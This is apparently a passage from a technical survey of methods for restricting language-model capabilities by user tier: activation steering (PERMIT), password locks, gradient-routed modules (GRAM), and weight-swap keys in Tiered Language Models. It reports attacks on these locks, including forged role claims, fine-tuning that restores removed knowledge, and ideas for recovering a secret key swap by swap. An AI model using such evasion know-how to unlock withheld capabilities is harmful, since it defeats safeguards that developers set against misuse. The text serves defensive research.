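The correct answers in this study came from an ordinary program that compared the tables and columns each question needs with those each role may see. A company with rules that exact has little reason to let a language model enforce them. The company can let the model write any query and have the database reject the forbidden ones, as databases have done for decades. Model-based checks are more useful when nobody can write the rule down precisely, for example when staff may discuss a project in general terms but may not reveal its strategy.

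### Steering the model's internal activity

Two methods from overlapping groups of researchers in China change the model's activations, the internal numbers that safeguard probes read. Both rely on the observation that when a model is given the same question with different permission statements, the activations in its middle layers form a separate cluster for each permission. The server can therefore push the activations towards the cluster that matches the user's permission. It takes the permission from its own records, so the user supplies no label that could be forged.

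In *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) control access by permission without training the model. They run a small set of labelled questions through it and average the activations for each permission to get an anchor. For each new request, the system measures how far the activations are from the user's anchor. It leaves the activations unchanged if the distance is small and refuses the request if the distance is very large.

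In between, the system changes the activation *h* to *h* + α(*c* − *h*) − β Σ(*c*ⱼ − *h*), where *c* is the anchor for the user's permission and the *c*ⱼ are the anchors for permissions the user lacks. α is 0.6 and β is 0.02. Real activations consist of thousands of numbers, but this example uses one. If *h* is 5, the user's anchor is 10 and the user lacks one permission, whose anchor is 2, then the α term adds 3 and the β term adds 0.06, which moves the activation to 8.06.

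The tests used 11,000 invented business questions for five departments and three models of seven or eight billion parameters. Forbidden terms appeared in answers at a rate of 0.5% to 0.9%, compared with 1.8% to 3.3% when the prompt simply stated the rules. Attacks in which the user pretended to have another role succeeded 8% to 10% of the time, compared with roughly 30% against written rules. Answers took 10% to 25% longer than with a plain prompt.

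The attack results are more impressive than the results on forbidden terms. Even a model with no rules used forbidden terms at a rate of only 2.5% to 4.7%, so that measure had little room to improve, and it can miss a secret that the model expresses in other words. There is also some doubt about how much the steering contributes. The violation rate was 1.3% both with α at zero and at the value the researchers chose, so the refusal threshold may account for much of the benefit.

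In *PERMIT*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add a small amount of training. They found that a few directions account for most of the change that a permission statement causes in a model's activations. In a model whose activations have 3,584 dimensions, 13 directions covered 80% of the variation. PERMIT learns a set of such directions, which all permissions share, and a small adjustment for each permission. It extracts the part of the activation that lies along the shared directions, applies the user's adjustment to that part, and adds the resulting change back to the full activation. The rest of the activation stays the same, which should protect the model's other abilities. The main model's weights don't change either.

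The adjustment has two versions. The offset version can shift the extracted numbers and mix them together, while the gated version can only shrink each number by multiplying it by a value between 0 and 1. The researchers tried both on about 16,000 documents from a medical administration system, with four kinds of staff and four levels of access for each. The table shows how often answers revealed information beyond the user's access level.

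| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 96.8% | 97.0% |
| Rules in the prompt | 9.0% | 42.2% |
| PERMIT, gated version | 0.1% | 11.0% |
| PERMIT, offset version | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The offset version was nearly as good as written rules at giving Llama users the facts they were entitled to, and much better for Qwen users. It added at most about a tenth of a second to answers that took over two seconds. When users of the Llama model claimed to be administrators, 1% of the answers leaked something, compared with 14% under written rules.

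Unlike SudoLM, PERMIT can give a partial answer, so a clerk could learn the date of an appointment without the diagnosis. But the secrets in this test were in records that the system supplied with the question. If a record has separate fields for the name, address and identity number, an ordinary program can delete the forbidden fields before the record reaches the model, so the model can't reveal them. Steering makes more sense for letters and meeting notes, where permitted and forbidden facts may share a sentence. Sun and colleagues describe PERMIT as strengthening existing access controls rather than replacing them.

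### Where a lock of this kind is good enough

*Locket* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) argues that password locks are a poor way to sell individual features of a chatbot, one reason being that users can share passwords. It adds that existing locks degrade the model's other abilities, that most fail against adversarial prompts, and that nobody has shown them working for several features at once. Although the paper promotes a rival design, in which the provider's own permission check chooses adapters, its objection about sharing still holds.

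A server can fix much of this by adding the credential after the user logs in. The user never sees the credential and can share only the account, which the provider can close. Forged claims remain a problem wherever the model reads the credential as text, as the pretend chief executives showed.

A more serious weakness is that the locked ability is still in the weights. Greenblatt and colleagues found that further training often restored most of it, even without the password. El Feghali and colleagues see this as a weakness of every design that puts the credential in the input, so they moved theirs into the arrangement of the weights. Steering offers even less protection against somebody with a copy of the model, who can run it without the steering. None of these methods is therefore suitable for an open-weight release that has to keep a dangerous ability from the public.

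He and colleagues point out that people who can only send requests to a hosted model cannot retrain it. To keep it that way, the provider should not offer customers fine-tuning on a locked model.

A company assistant on the company's own servers meets these conditions. Employees log in, the server supplies their roles, only the technical team can access the weights, and the company can check who asked for what. The assistant might explain the dismissal procedure in detail to the personnel department and refer everyone else to a manager. Occasionally giving the detailed explanation to the wrong person would do little harm. Salaries and patient records need firmer protection, which the company can provide by leaving them out of the training data and using database permissions to control who can retrieve them.

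## Keeping restricted knowledge in parts that can be switched off

Separately filtered models each need their own training run, so several research groups have tried to produce both the public model and the restricted one from a single run. During training, they steer the restricted knowledge into a marked group of weights, called a module. The developer can then use the full model or remove the module, which leaves roughly the model that filtering would have produced.

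Roland and colleagues, most of them at the company AE Studio and two at Anthropic, developed the version with the most evidence, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). It builds on an earlier technique called gradient routing, and they have tried it on models of up to five billion parameters.

### Choosing which weights learn from which text

In ordinary training, a program scores the model's prediction errors as a number, the loss. It then calculates how a small change to each weight would raise or lower the loss, and uses these results, called gradients, to adjust the weights. Training on any text can change every weight, so what a model learns about viruses ends up spread through the network.

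In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) multiplied the gradients by numbers that depend on the text. Multiplying by 1 lets a weight learn as usual, and multiplying by 0 leaves it unchanged. If a developer sets the multiplier to 0 outside one small region whenever the text concerns viruses, only that region learns from the text. The model still uses all its weights to make each prediction.

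The researchers tested this on a model with 700 million parameters. They routed the gradients of 20 tokens, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units raised the loss on a collection of biology texts by 1.69, but it raised the loss on ordinary web text by 1.94, so the deletion had badly damaged the whole model. The researchers repaired it with a little training on ordinary text, then tried to restore the biology knowledge by training on two of the biology texts. The biology loss stayed 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for ordinary text. The deletion had removed some biology knowledge but had not separated it cleanly from the model's other knowledge.

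The routing also affected words the researchers had not chosen. When they left the 20 tokens out of the measurement, the biology loss was still 0.17 higher. In another model they routed only the token "California" to a single number in the activations, and that number came to represent Oregon, Sacramento and other related words. They call this absorption. Once a region contains features that help predict text on a subject, the model also uses them on unlabelled text about that subject. This reduces the errors on that text, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same thing. Absorption would be very useful because no developer can label every dangerous passage in trillions of tokens.

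Shilov, Cloud and colleagues refined the method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) and called their version selective gradient masking. Text labelled restricted updates only the dedicated weights. For some text labelled harmless, the program sets the dedicated weights to zero, so the model learns to work without them. All other text updates the whole network as usual.

They used this method to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. An attacker then needed 350 steps of fine-tuning to bring the model's biology back to the level of an unfiltered model. Strict filtering, which also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science, also took 350 steps to reverse, while an unlearning method called RMU took only 50. The method made general performance slightly worse, equivalent to training an ordinary model with about 5% less computing power.

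Shilov and colleagues also measured absorption, using children's stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The part of the network meant to stay free of Spanish learned only as much from those tokens as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000, less than 1% as many. If they had instead filtered out the labelled Spanish, the model would have learned from all 144 million unlabelled tokens.

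### How GRAM divides a model

GRAM applies this to several subjects at once. In each layer it keeps one large feed-forward part, the core, and adds a small module for each restricted subject. The layer adds up the outputs of whichever parts are on:

h_out = Σ m_i E_i(h_in)

h_in stands for the activations entering the layer, E₁ is the core, and E₂ to E₅ are four modules. Each m_i is 1 if E_i is on and 0 if it is off, and m₁ is always 1. If E₂ holds virology knowledge, a vetted virologist gets E₁(h_in) + E₂(h_in), and a member of the public gets E₁(h_in) alone. Each of the four modules can be on or off, so one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 capability profiles.

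Training proceeds in batches of text, and the label on a batch decides which parts take part and which parts learn.

| Text in the batch | Parts that make the prediction | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General text, usually | Core | Core |
| General text, sometimes | Core and one random module | Core and that module |
| Virology | Core and the virology module | The module always, the core sometimes |

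"Core" in the last column includes everything else the subjects share, such as the attention parts of each layer. The developer controls the process with three settings:

- Auxiliary spread, p_as, is the probability that the core also learns from a restricted batch.
- Core robustness, p_cr, is the probability that a random module joins in on a batch of general text.
- The auxiliary factor, p_af, controls how often training draws on each restricted subject. A factor of 3 means three times as often as its share of the data.

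Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives a simpler description, in which the general weights (the core) stay frozen whenever the model trains on virology text. But in the main experiment on real data, p_as was 0.5, so the core learned from about half the restricted batches. The researchers accepted some leakage because both the core and the modules work better when the core has trained on some restricted text.

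### Measuring loss in training time

A model without a virology module will have a higher loss on virology papers, but the raw difference is hard to interpret. Reducing the loss gets harder as training goes on, and some subjects are easier to predict than others. Roland and colleagues therefore compare each model with a baseline, an ordinary model of the same size trained on all the data. The compute ratio is the amount of training the baseline needed to reach the other model's loss, divided by the baseline's whole training run:

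CR(M, D) = L⁻¹(ℓ(M, D)) / L⁻¹(ℓ(baseline, D))

ℓ(M, D) is the loss of model M on dataset D. L(s) is the baseline's loss on D after s training steps, and L⁻¹ turns a loss back into a number of steps. If the baseline trained for 10,000 steps, and another model predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did at step 5,000, the other model's ratio is 0.5. A ratio of 1 matches the finished baseline. For general text and permitted subjects, higher is better, while for removed subjects, lower is better.

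A model with a ratio of 0.5 can have a loss only slightly higher than the baseline's, so the ratio doesn't measure the share of ability the model keeps. The researchers fit the baseline's progress with a power law, under which most of the improvement comes early. If the loss fell in proportion to s^(−0.1), an invented but plausible figure, the model's loss would be only 7% higher than the baseline's. How much that would hinder somebody with a practical task in virology is unknown.

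The ratio makes the trade-offs between settings easy to see. In tests on small models, raising p_as from 0 to 1 improved the score on permitted subjects from 0.88 to 1.04, but it also raised the score on removed subjects from 0.69 to 0.89. With p_cr at 0, the core scored 0.98 on general text by itself but only 0.87 with a module on, because the modules had never trained on general text. Middle values brought both scores to about 0.93. With p_cr at 1, the core came to depend on having a module on, and its score without one fell to 0.79.

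### Three experiments

The first experiment used two million computer-written children's stories, sorted into 48 topics. The researchers trained a model with 26 million parameters, in which deadlines, aliens, bygone eras and cultural traditions each had their own module. They then had the model continue a story that opens with a boy waking to a strange whirring sound. With the alien module on, the boy finds a small glowing alien in his yard, whereas with it off he sees tiny robots working in the fields.

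Turning off the modules worked about as well as filtering. The alien score was 0.99 with the alien module on and 0.69 with all four modules off, and the model trained without alien stories also scored 0.69. For bygone eras, the score was still 0.90 with every module off, and filtering did no better. A model presumably learns from the other stories most of what it needs to predict one set in the past, so neither method had much to remove. The separation also held when the researchers used 20 modules instead of four.

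The second experiment used real texts and models with 800 million parameters. The restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code. The researchers compared GRAM with filtering, with adapters added to a filtered base model, and with an unlearning method called MaxEnt, which trains a finished model to make its predictions on restricted text as uncertain as possible. The attack in the table is the fine-tuning test described earlier, using about half a million tokens from each removed subject.

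| Method | General text | Permitted subjects | Removed subjects | Removed subjects after attack | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 5 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Adapters | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 1 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 1 |

These are averages over five profiles, one with every restricted subject removed and four with a single subject permitted. GRAM closely matched filtering with a fifth of the training compute. Unlearning with MaxEnt looked best before the attack, but the attack restored nearly all the restricted knowledge, so MaxEnt had mostly hidden it rather than removing it. The adapters resisted the attack slightly better than GRAM did.

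GRAM scored higher than filtering on permitted subjects. Roland and colleagues suggest that training on all four subjects helped with each of them. But they also set p_af to 3 or 4 for GRAM, which gave its modules extra training on restricted text and may explain part of the difference.

Scores differed widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. Roland and colleagues published separate scores for the profile with only the virology module on. Lisp fell to 0.07, so the model had lost almost everything it would have gained from training on the language. Nuclear physics fell to 0.65 and cybersecurity only to 0.76. The core had trained on ordinary code and general scientific papers, which probably taught it much of what the cybersecurity papers contain. Cybersecurity was the hardest of the four subjects to remove in this test, and it is also the field in which Anthropic and OpenAI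 have built their most elaborate tiers.

In the third experiment, the researchers trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to five billion parameters, and gave the larger ones more data. This table shows three of the sizes, with virology permitted and the other three subjects removed.

| Parameters | Removed subjects: filtering | GRAM | Adapters | After attack: filtering | GRAM | Adapters |
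|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| 800 million | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

All three methods improved with model size, and GRAM stayed close to filtering throughout. This is encouraging for using GRAM on commercial models, but there are two reasons to be careful about the trend. First, the attacker always had the same half a million tokens. By the paper's data sizes, that was about a fifth of what the smallest baseline was trained on for each subject and about 0.2% of what the largest was trained on, so the attack got relatively weaker as the models grew. Second, Roland and colleagues caution that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, even though they fall further behind a baseline that has also improved.

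GRAM's score on virology, the permitted subject, is clearly an outlier at five billion parameters. It rose to 1.51, from 1.02 at two billion, which would mean that GRAM beat the baseline by a wide margin. The researchers attribute this to a change in how they added up gradients from several small batches before each adjustment to the weights. They think their earlier method diluted what the modules learned in the smaller runs, where they had compensated by showing the modules restricted text more often. At five billion parameters, they fixed the dilution but kept the extra text.

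A check at 200 million parameters supports this account. The same fix raised GRAM's score on permitted subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and left removal almost unchanged. The 1.51 therefore probably reflects too much practice on virology, and it comes from a single run. Roland and colleagues expect a corrected run to score about the same as filtering and adapters.

### Modules compared with adapters

Adapters did as well as GRAM in the main tests, and they are simpler because they leave pretraining unchanged. They can also cover material that appeared after pretraining ended.

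The shape of the added part seems to make little difference. Roland and colleagues built a version of GRAM from LoRA adapters and a version of the adapter method from small feed-forward modules, both with 100 million parameters. Each behaved much like the original method with the same training procedure. The difference between the methods is when the model trains on the restricted text, which GRAM mixes in throughout pretraining and the adapter method adds at the end.

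This mattered when a user needed several subjects. The next table compares the profile with only virology on to the one with all four subjects on.

| Text | GRAM, virology on | GRAM, all on | Adapters, virology on | Adapters, all on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Virology | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.76 (off) | 0.95 | 0.72 (off) | 0.79 |
| Nuclear physics | 0.65 (off) | 0.96 | 0.60 (off) | 0.83 |
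| Lisp | 0.07 (off) | 0.84 | 0.10 (off) | 0.84 |

With all four adapters on, the cybersecurity score rose only from 0.72 to 0.79, so a user cleared for everything would get little more cybersecurity capability than a user not cleared for it. General performance also dropped sharply. GRAM lost far less general performance, even though it had never trained with more than one module on. The researchers have no clear explanation for the difference. One plausible cause is p_cr, which trains the modules not to interfere with each other on general text, whereas each adapter is trained alone.

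Since a provider can train an extra adapter for a particular combination, GRAM's advantage depends on how many combinations people actually ask for.

GRAM also did better when the researchers removed the labels from half the training data of models with 400 million parameters. Filtering and adapters treated unlabelled text as general text, so the shared weights learned from every unlabelled virology paper. GRAM turned on all its modules for unlabelled text and trained them along with the shared weights. With all restricted subjects removed, GRAM scored 0.60 and the other two methods scored 0.85.

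Absorption is the proposed reason. Training on labelled virology papers makes the virology module the part of the network that best predicts such papers. When an unlabelled one arrives, the module contributes most to the prediction and receives most of the update, so deleting it later also removes much of what the model learned from unlabelled papers. Shilov and colleagues saw something similar in their bilingual model, where Spanish text changed the Spanish weights proportionally more than the rest, even with the masks off.

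After fine-tuning by an attacker, GRAM's lead shrank to 0.76 against 0.85 for filtering and 0.86 for adapters. The experiment also removed labels at random, whereas a real classifier would more often miss unusual cases, such as a dangerous method buried in a paper about something else. A module trained on the obvious cases might absorb these unusual ones less well. Roland and colleagues list such errors among their topics for future study.

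### Other ways to divide a model

Several designs divide a model by who owns the data. In *AdapterSwap* (2024), Fleshman, Khan and colleagues split a collection of documents among low-rank adapters and combine only the adapters whose documents a user has the right to see. In their experiments, this let them add new data efficiently and gave an organisation fine-grained control over access and deletion. Locket, by He and colleagues, applies a similar idea to paid features, using the provider's permission check to choose the adapters.

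*FlexOlmo* (2025) goes further and lets owners keep their data on their own systems. Each owner trains a feed-forward part, called an expert, on its own closed data. The developers then join the experts into one model with a routing system that chooses which to use, and anybody running the model can leave some out. They tested models with up to 37 billion parameters on 31 tasks. Combining an expert trained on public data with those of other owners gave an average relative improvement of 41%. This figure measures how much the closed data adds, but not how well leaving out an expert protects against an attacker.

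FlexOlmo's general expert matters because a design without a shared part can fail badly when restricted data is scarce. Roland and colleagues also tested DEMix, which gives each subject an expert of equal size and has no shared part. On the children's stories, it scored only 0.25 on general text and 0.18 on permitted topics, because each expert had to learn basic language on its own, in some cases from very little text.

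A developer may instead want to remove a single book or article. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on about six million Wikipedia articles and made each article removable. Each layer has 500 shared units and a pool of 8,000 others. Each article's title determines a random-looking selection of 100 units from the pool, and the model uses only these and the shared units when it trains on that article. Facts that appear in many articles build up in the shared units, while a fact found in only one article tends to be stored in that article's 100 units, where other texts interfere with it less.

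When the researchers ran the model with a similar article's units instead of the target article's, the model lost most facts unique to the target but kept those that also appeared in other articles. A model retrained without the target article behaved much the same way. Conventional unlearning damaged related facts about as fast as the target facts.

This level of detail suits a publisher's takedown request better than a virology tier. Switching off a selection also leaves its weights in the file, and anyone with the file and the method could work out the selection from the title. Ghosal and colleagues note that a developer can set the units to zero permanently, but with these numbers each unit serves about 75,000 articles. Deleting one article this way would remove, on average, only one or two of the 100 units from each article that shares any with it, though the damage could add up after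 thousands of deletions.

In *No More, No Less*, Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) limit how much of each weight table a request can use. They replace a table *W* with the product of two others, *B* and *A*, and let a request use only the first *g* columns of *B* and the first *g* rows of *A*:

W(g) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B_gA_g

The number *g* caps the rank of the table, which is roughly the number of independent patterns the table can pass on. A monitor checks the request, a rule sets *g*, and the model runs at that setting. Each fine-tuning step trains the model at full rank and at a random lower rank, so that the lower settings still work. The researchers report that they could suppress chosen abilities with limited damage to others.

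The method has a single setting that runs from weak to strong, and each level contains everything in the levels below it. This is a drawback for access tiers because the method cannot give one user virology without cybersecurity and another user cybersecurity without virology, whereas GRAM's separate switches can. The method does suit the principle in the title, that a simple request should get no more of the model than it needs. GRAM also allows partial access. When Roland and colleagues multiplied a module's output by a number between 0 and 1, the score on that module's subject rose smoothly with the number, and general performance stayed level.

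### Knowledge that overlaps

All these methods assume that restricted knowledge can be separated from the rest. The overlap between them, called entanglement, makes this separation difficult. Cloud and colleagues point out that much of what a person needs to build a biological weapon is ordinary biology, so a model could learn enough from harmless textbooks even if a filter caught every paper on weapons. Removing the textbooks too would make the model useless to biology students.

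Zhang and colleagues, who steer activations instead, think the overlap is too extensive for dividing up the weights to be practical. GRAM's results partly contradict this, since general performance stayed within about 5% of the baseline's, measured in training compute, which is better than their argument suggests. But the scores of 0.76 for cybersecurity and 0.90 for bygone eras show that when knowledge is entangled, deletion does little harm but also removes little. A better training method might not help, because filtering has the same limit.

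A user can also supply the missing knowledge. If someone pastes several virology papers into a prompt, a generally capable model may make good use of them even without a virology module. Data filtering is open to this attack, and Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be too. They regard removal as one safeguard among several.

The GRAM models that researchers have tested only continue text. To turn one into an assistant, a developer would have to train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, and nobody knows whether this would strengthen or weaken the separation. Training a virology assistant might require examples about virology, which would again have to go to the right module. The evaluations also measure only how well a model predicts text. A low score on nuclear physics papers suggests that the model would be worse at nuclear physics, but no one has tested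 it on problems in the field.

### Switching modules for users and deleting them for release

On a hosted service, the server would look up the user's tier and set the switches for each request. A vetted virology laboratory would get the core and one module, and the public would get only the core. The requests could still share most of their computation, much as they do with adapters. A jailbreak could not turn on the virology module, because the user's text does not affect the switches. It could still extract anything the core had learned, so the provider would want to keep its classifiers for subjects that are hard to separate from the core, such as cybersecurity.

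The provider could also keep the modules off the servers that handle public traffic. Someone who stole the weights from those servers would then get only the core.

No provider is known to do this yet. Anthropic says it has not used GRAM in any production model and is unsure whether it ever will. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that building it into a commercial training system would take significant effort and add complexity that developers may prefer to avoid. A developer would also have to choose the restricted subjects before pretraining, the most expensive stage. If another subject later turned out to be dangerous, knowledge of it would already be spread through the core.

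Switches can't protect an open-weight release, because anyone who downloads the weights can turn the restricted modules back on. The developer has to delete those modules before publishing, which leaves a model similar to one trained on filtered data.

The developer would then have to send the missing modules separately to every approved laboratory, with one file for each subject. In the 800-million-parameter model, each module has about 49 million weights, or roughly 100 megabytes at two bytes per weight.

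## Unlocking openly released weights with a secret key

In June 2026, El Feghali and colleagues presented Tiered Language Models, a method that avoids sending approved users any extra weights. The secret key is a list of parts of the model that should change places. Anyone who loads the file as released gets the public configuration, while anyone who first makes the listed changes gets the keyed configuration, which also has the restricted capability.

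Users cannot make these changes through prompts, so jailbreaks and invented credentials have no effect on this lock. The danger comes from people who have the full weights file.

### How a change of order changes the model

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and neurons, which respond to patterns in their input. Every head and neuron reads the activations arriving at its layer and adds its output to them. The key swaps some heads with heads in other layers and some neurons with neurons in other layers, moving about 5% of the weights in total.

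A model with two neurons in sequence shows why their order matters. Each neuron adds its output to a running value *x*. Neuron A outputs 0.5·max(0, *x*), and neuron B outputs 2·max(0, *x* − 1). If the input is 1 and A comes first, A adds 0.5 to give 1.5. B then adds 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the result is 2.5. If B comes first, it adds nothing, because *x* − 1 is 0. A then adds 0.5, so the result is 1.5.

The two orders give the same output for some inputs. For an input of 0.5, B adds nothing in either position, so both orders give 0.75. In a full-sized model, the researchers want the two orders to behave alike on ordinary text and differently on restricted text.

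The members of a pair must come from different layers. Neurons in the same layer all read the same value and the model adds up their outputs, so changing their order has no effect. Making the swaps a second time undoes them. McGill-NLP's *TLM-70M*, a later model card from the same research group, gives commands for switching to the keyed configuration and back, which restores every weight exactly.

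### Training both configurations together

Rearranging an ordinary model damages it. El Feghali and colleagues swapped randomly chosen heads and neurons in Qwen3‑8B, an already trained model with eight billion parameters. Moving 5% of the weights lowered its score on the multiple-choice test MMLU from 74.7% to 50.8%. Each layer had learned to work with the usual outputs of earlier layers, and the swaps changed those outputs. A developer therefore has to prepare a model for its key during pretraining.

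In this first stage, both configurations learn from the same ordinary web text, which contains none of the restricted material. The program measures each configuration's prediction errors. It adjusts the weights that the key moves, called the tier weights, to reduce only the keyed configuration's errors. It adjusts the other 95% of the weights to reduce both configurations' errors, giving the two equal importance.

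The public configuration still uses the tier weights, but in different positions, which they aren't tuned for. Training can't adjust the tier weights to suit the public configuration, so it has to make the rest of the network predict well despite them. The public configuration comes to rely mainly on the other 95% of the weights, and the developer can later change the tier weights without affecting it much.

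In the second stage, the developer freezes the 95% and trains only the tier weights, now with the restricted text. The objective has two main parts:

L = L_priv + β·KL

L_priv is the keyed configuration's average prediction error on the restricted text. KL measures how far the public configuration's behaviour on ordinary text has drifted since the end of pretraining:

KL = Σ p(w) log(p(w)/q(w))

The sum runs over every possible next token *w*. The public configuration gave *w* probability p(w) before this stage and gives it q(w) now. Suppose a recipe can continue with "lemon" or "tomato", with original probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If they drift to 0.5 and 0.5, KL is 0.02. If they drift to 0.1 and 0.9, it is 0.75. The setting β controls how heavily training penalises this drift, and the researchers used 0.1. A smaller β let the keyed configuration learn more Spanish but allowed the public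 one to drift further.

| Stage | Text | What the tier weights learn from | What the other weights learn from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Ordinary web text | The keyed configuration's errors | Both configurations' errors |
| Private fine-tuning | Restricted and ordinary text | The keyed configuration's errors on restricted text, and the public configuration's drift on ordinary text | Nothing, because they stay frozen |

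Measuring drift requires keeping a frozen copy of the original model in memory. The researchers also tried replacing the KL term with more training on ordinary text, which does not need this copy. With this change, the keyed configuration learned Spanish better, but the public one kept its old behaviour slightly less well, and the method was less reliable with several tiers.

El Feghali and colleagues tested whether a developer could skip the first stage and rely on the second to repair the damage. They gave an ordinary 180-million-parameter model the same key and the same Spanish training. Under the key, its loss on ordinary text started above 5, compared with about 3.1 for the tiered model after pretraining. The loss then fell, but never to the tiered model's level.

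GRAM's modules need labelled restricted text throughout pretraining, whereas this method lets a developer choose the restricted subject after pretraining. But it adds knowledge to the keyed configuration without removing any from the public one, so if the web text in the first stage covers virology, both configurations will contain that knowledge. To prevent this, the developer would still have to filter the text beforehand, with the usual difficulty of separating dangerous biology from textbook biology.

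### What the keyed configuration learned

Spanish was the first stand-in for a restricted capability. At 180 million parameters, the keyed configuration learned to predict Spanish web text about as well as an ordinary model with the same training. The public configuration stayed poor at Spanish, and its English hardly changed.

The public configuration of the 650-million-parameter model kept repeating the prompt "La capital de España es" ("The capital of Spain is"). The keyed configuration continued in proper Spanish, though its output identified the capital only as one of the cities in the province of Madrid. Tests with Portuguese gave similar results.

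The second stand-in was instruction following. The researchers trained the keyed configuration of the larger model on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers. On AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model picks the better of two answers, the keyed configuration won over 85% of the time and the public one about 15%. When asked for commentary on the winning play of a championship game, the keyed configuration described a quarterback's pass to a receiver, while the public one mostly repeated that the pass was a touchdown pass.

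For the third, the researchers invented 400 people, each with an age, a profession, a hobby and a salary. They wrote each biography in all 24 orders of the four facts, which gave 9,600 texts, and trained the smaller model on them. They then gave it three facts about a person and asked for the fourth. The keyed configuration recalled the facts perfectly, and the public one recalled none.

These are clean separations, but locking the first two would be pointless because Alpaca is free to download and anybody can train the public configuration on it. The researchers' run took about an hour and a half on eight Nvidia H100 chips. A key can protect only what an attacker cannot easily teach the model again, such as private facts or scarce expertise.

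### Several tiers in one file

A file can also hold several tiers, each including those below it. The developer assigns a separate set of tier weights to each key. A user in the first tier applies the first key, a user in the second applies the first two, and so on. The sets don't overlap, so users can apply their keys in any order.

During pretraining, the program trains the public configuration at every step and rotates through the keyed ones. Fine-tuning then trains the tiers one at a time, starting with the lowest, and adds a third term to the objective that penalises changes to what the lower tiers have already learned.

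El Feghali and colleagues tried this on a 180-million-parameter model with three keys of 5% each. They taught the first tier German, the second Turkish and the third Spanish, using two billion tokens per language. Each tier learned its language, and the lower tiers kept theirs. The loss on ordinary text varied by less than 0.005 across the three rounds, far less than the gap of about 0.34 between their 180-million and 650-million-parameter models.

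With nested tiers, a user can't get the second subject without the first, which is also a drawback of the single strength setting that Rauba and colleagues proposed. The sets don't overlap, so it may be possible to train a model to accept the second key by itself, but the researchers tested only cumulative tiers. Their larger keys also made both configurations of the 180-million-parameter model slightly worse in pretraining, so a file with ten tiers would probably perform worse than one with three.

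### Training, storage and switching costs

Training both configurations at every step roughly doubles the computation. In tests at 180 million parameters, training the keyed configuration only once every 20 steps cut the extra computation to 5%, and that configuration was almost as good. The public configuration also needed about 6% more steps than an ordinary model to reach the same loss. If both figures hold together, a tiered model takes about 11% more computation than an ordinary one (1.05 × 1.06). That would be expensive for a commercial model, but much less so than a second pretraining run.

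The key itself takes up very little space. For a model with 100 billion parameters, El Feghali and colleagues project a key of about 266 KiB, compared with 1.9 GiB for an adapter holding 1% of the model's parameters, the size that did as well in Spanish. The figure for the key comes from counting how many keys are possible and calculating how many bits it takes to single out one of them. With N places and k swaps, the number of possible keys is:

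N! / ((N − 2k)! · 2^k · k!)

With four neurons and one swap, there are six possible keys. The researchers have not built the compact format, and their current key files are larger and in plain text.

The projected adapter is more than 7,000 times the size of the key, but it adds only two gigabytes to the 200 that a laboratory already downloads for the weights.

Switching configurations takes under 4 milliseconds on one H100 for models of up to a billion parameters, and about 41 milliseconds for one with 30 billion. The current software copies and rewrites the weights that move. The researchers propose leaving them in place and giving the chip a map of where to read them. A server might then handle public and authorised requests in one batch, which would remove much of the serving cost.

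### Attempts to get in without the key

In the first attack, someone who knows half of the 400 biographies trains the public configuration on them to try to recover the other half. After 100 passes through the data, the model had learned the biographies it was trained on but none of the others. An ordinary model gave the same result, as did a tiered model that had not been trained on any of the biographies before the attack.

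The researchers had built the biographies so that no fact could be inferred from another. For example, knowing one person's salary doesn't help predict anyone else's. A model that has never seen a biography can only guess at its contents, which makes leaks easy to detect. The result improves on password-locked models, where training on a modest part of the restricted material often brings back the rest.

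The facts of virology are related, though, so somebody who learns half of them will find the other half easier, and the same holds for a model. The useful test for an ability of this kind is whether the public configuration of a tiered model learns the subject faster than a model that never contained it. El Feghali and colleagues had suitable models for such a test in Spanish and instruction following, but neither the main paper nor its appendix reports one.

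Zero recall in the public configuration is weak evidence of tamper resistance. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tests a small classifier that sorts news stories into four topics. Setting one part of the classifier to zero removes all information about the topic from its output. The paper compares 14 versions that differ only in the scale of the frozen weights just before that part.

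All 14 versions give identical outputs, but an attacker may be able to restore the ability much faster in some than in others. The paper predicts that the signal available to an attacker who retrains the zeroed part will shrink with the square of the scale, so weights at an eighth of their normal size would give a sixty-fourth of the signal.

In the second attack, the attacker has part of the key. The researchers applied 100 random portions of each size, and recall stayed near zero until they used more than 90% of the swaps. Thieves rarely steal only part of a file, so the result is most useful as a hint about whether someone could work out the key piece by piece.

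Recall is too coarse to detect partial progress towards the key. A partly correct arrangement might predict the biographies a little better with each correct swap, long before it could recite one. An attacker could then try swaps one at a time and keep those that helped. The keyed configuration also predicts ordinary English well, so the attacker might be able to recognise progress without restricted text. Nobody knows whether this would work, and El Feghali and colleagues list such structured searches among the attacks they did not test.

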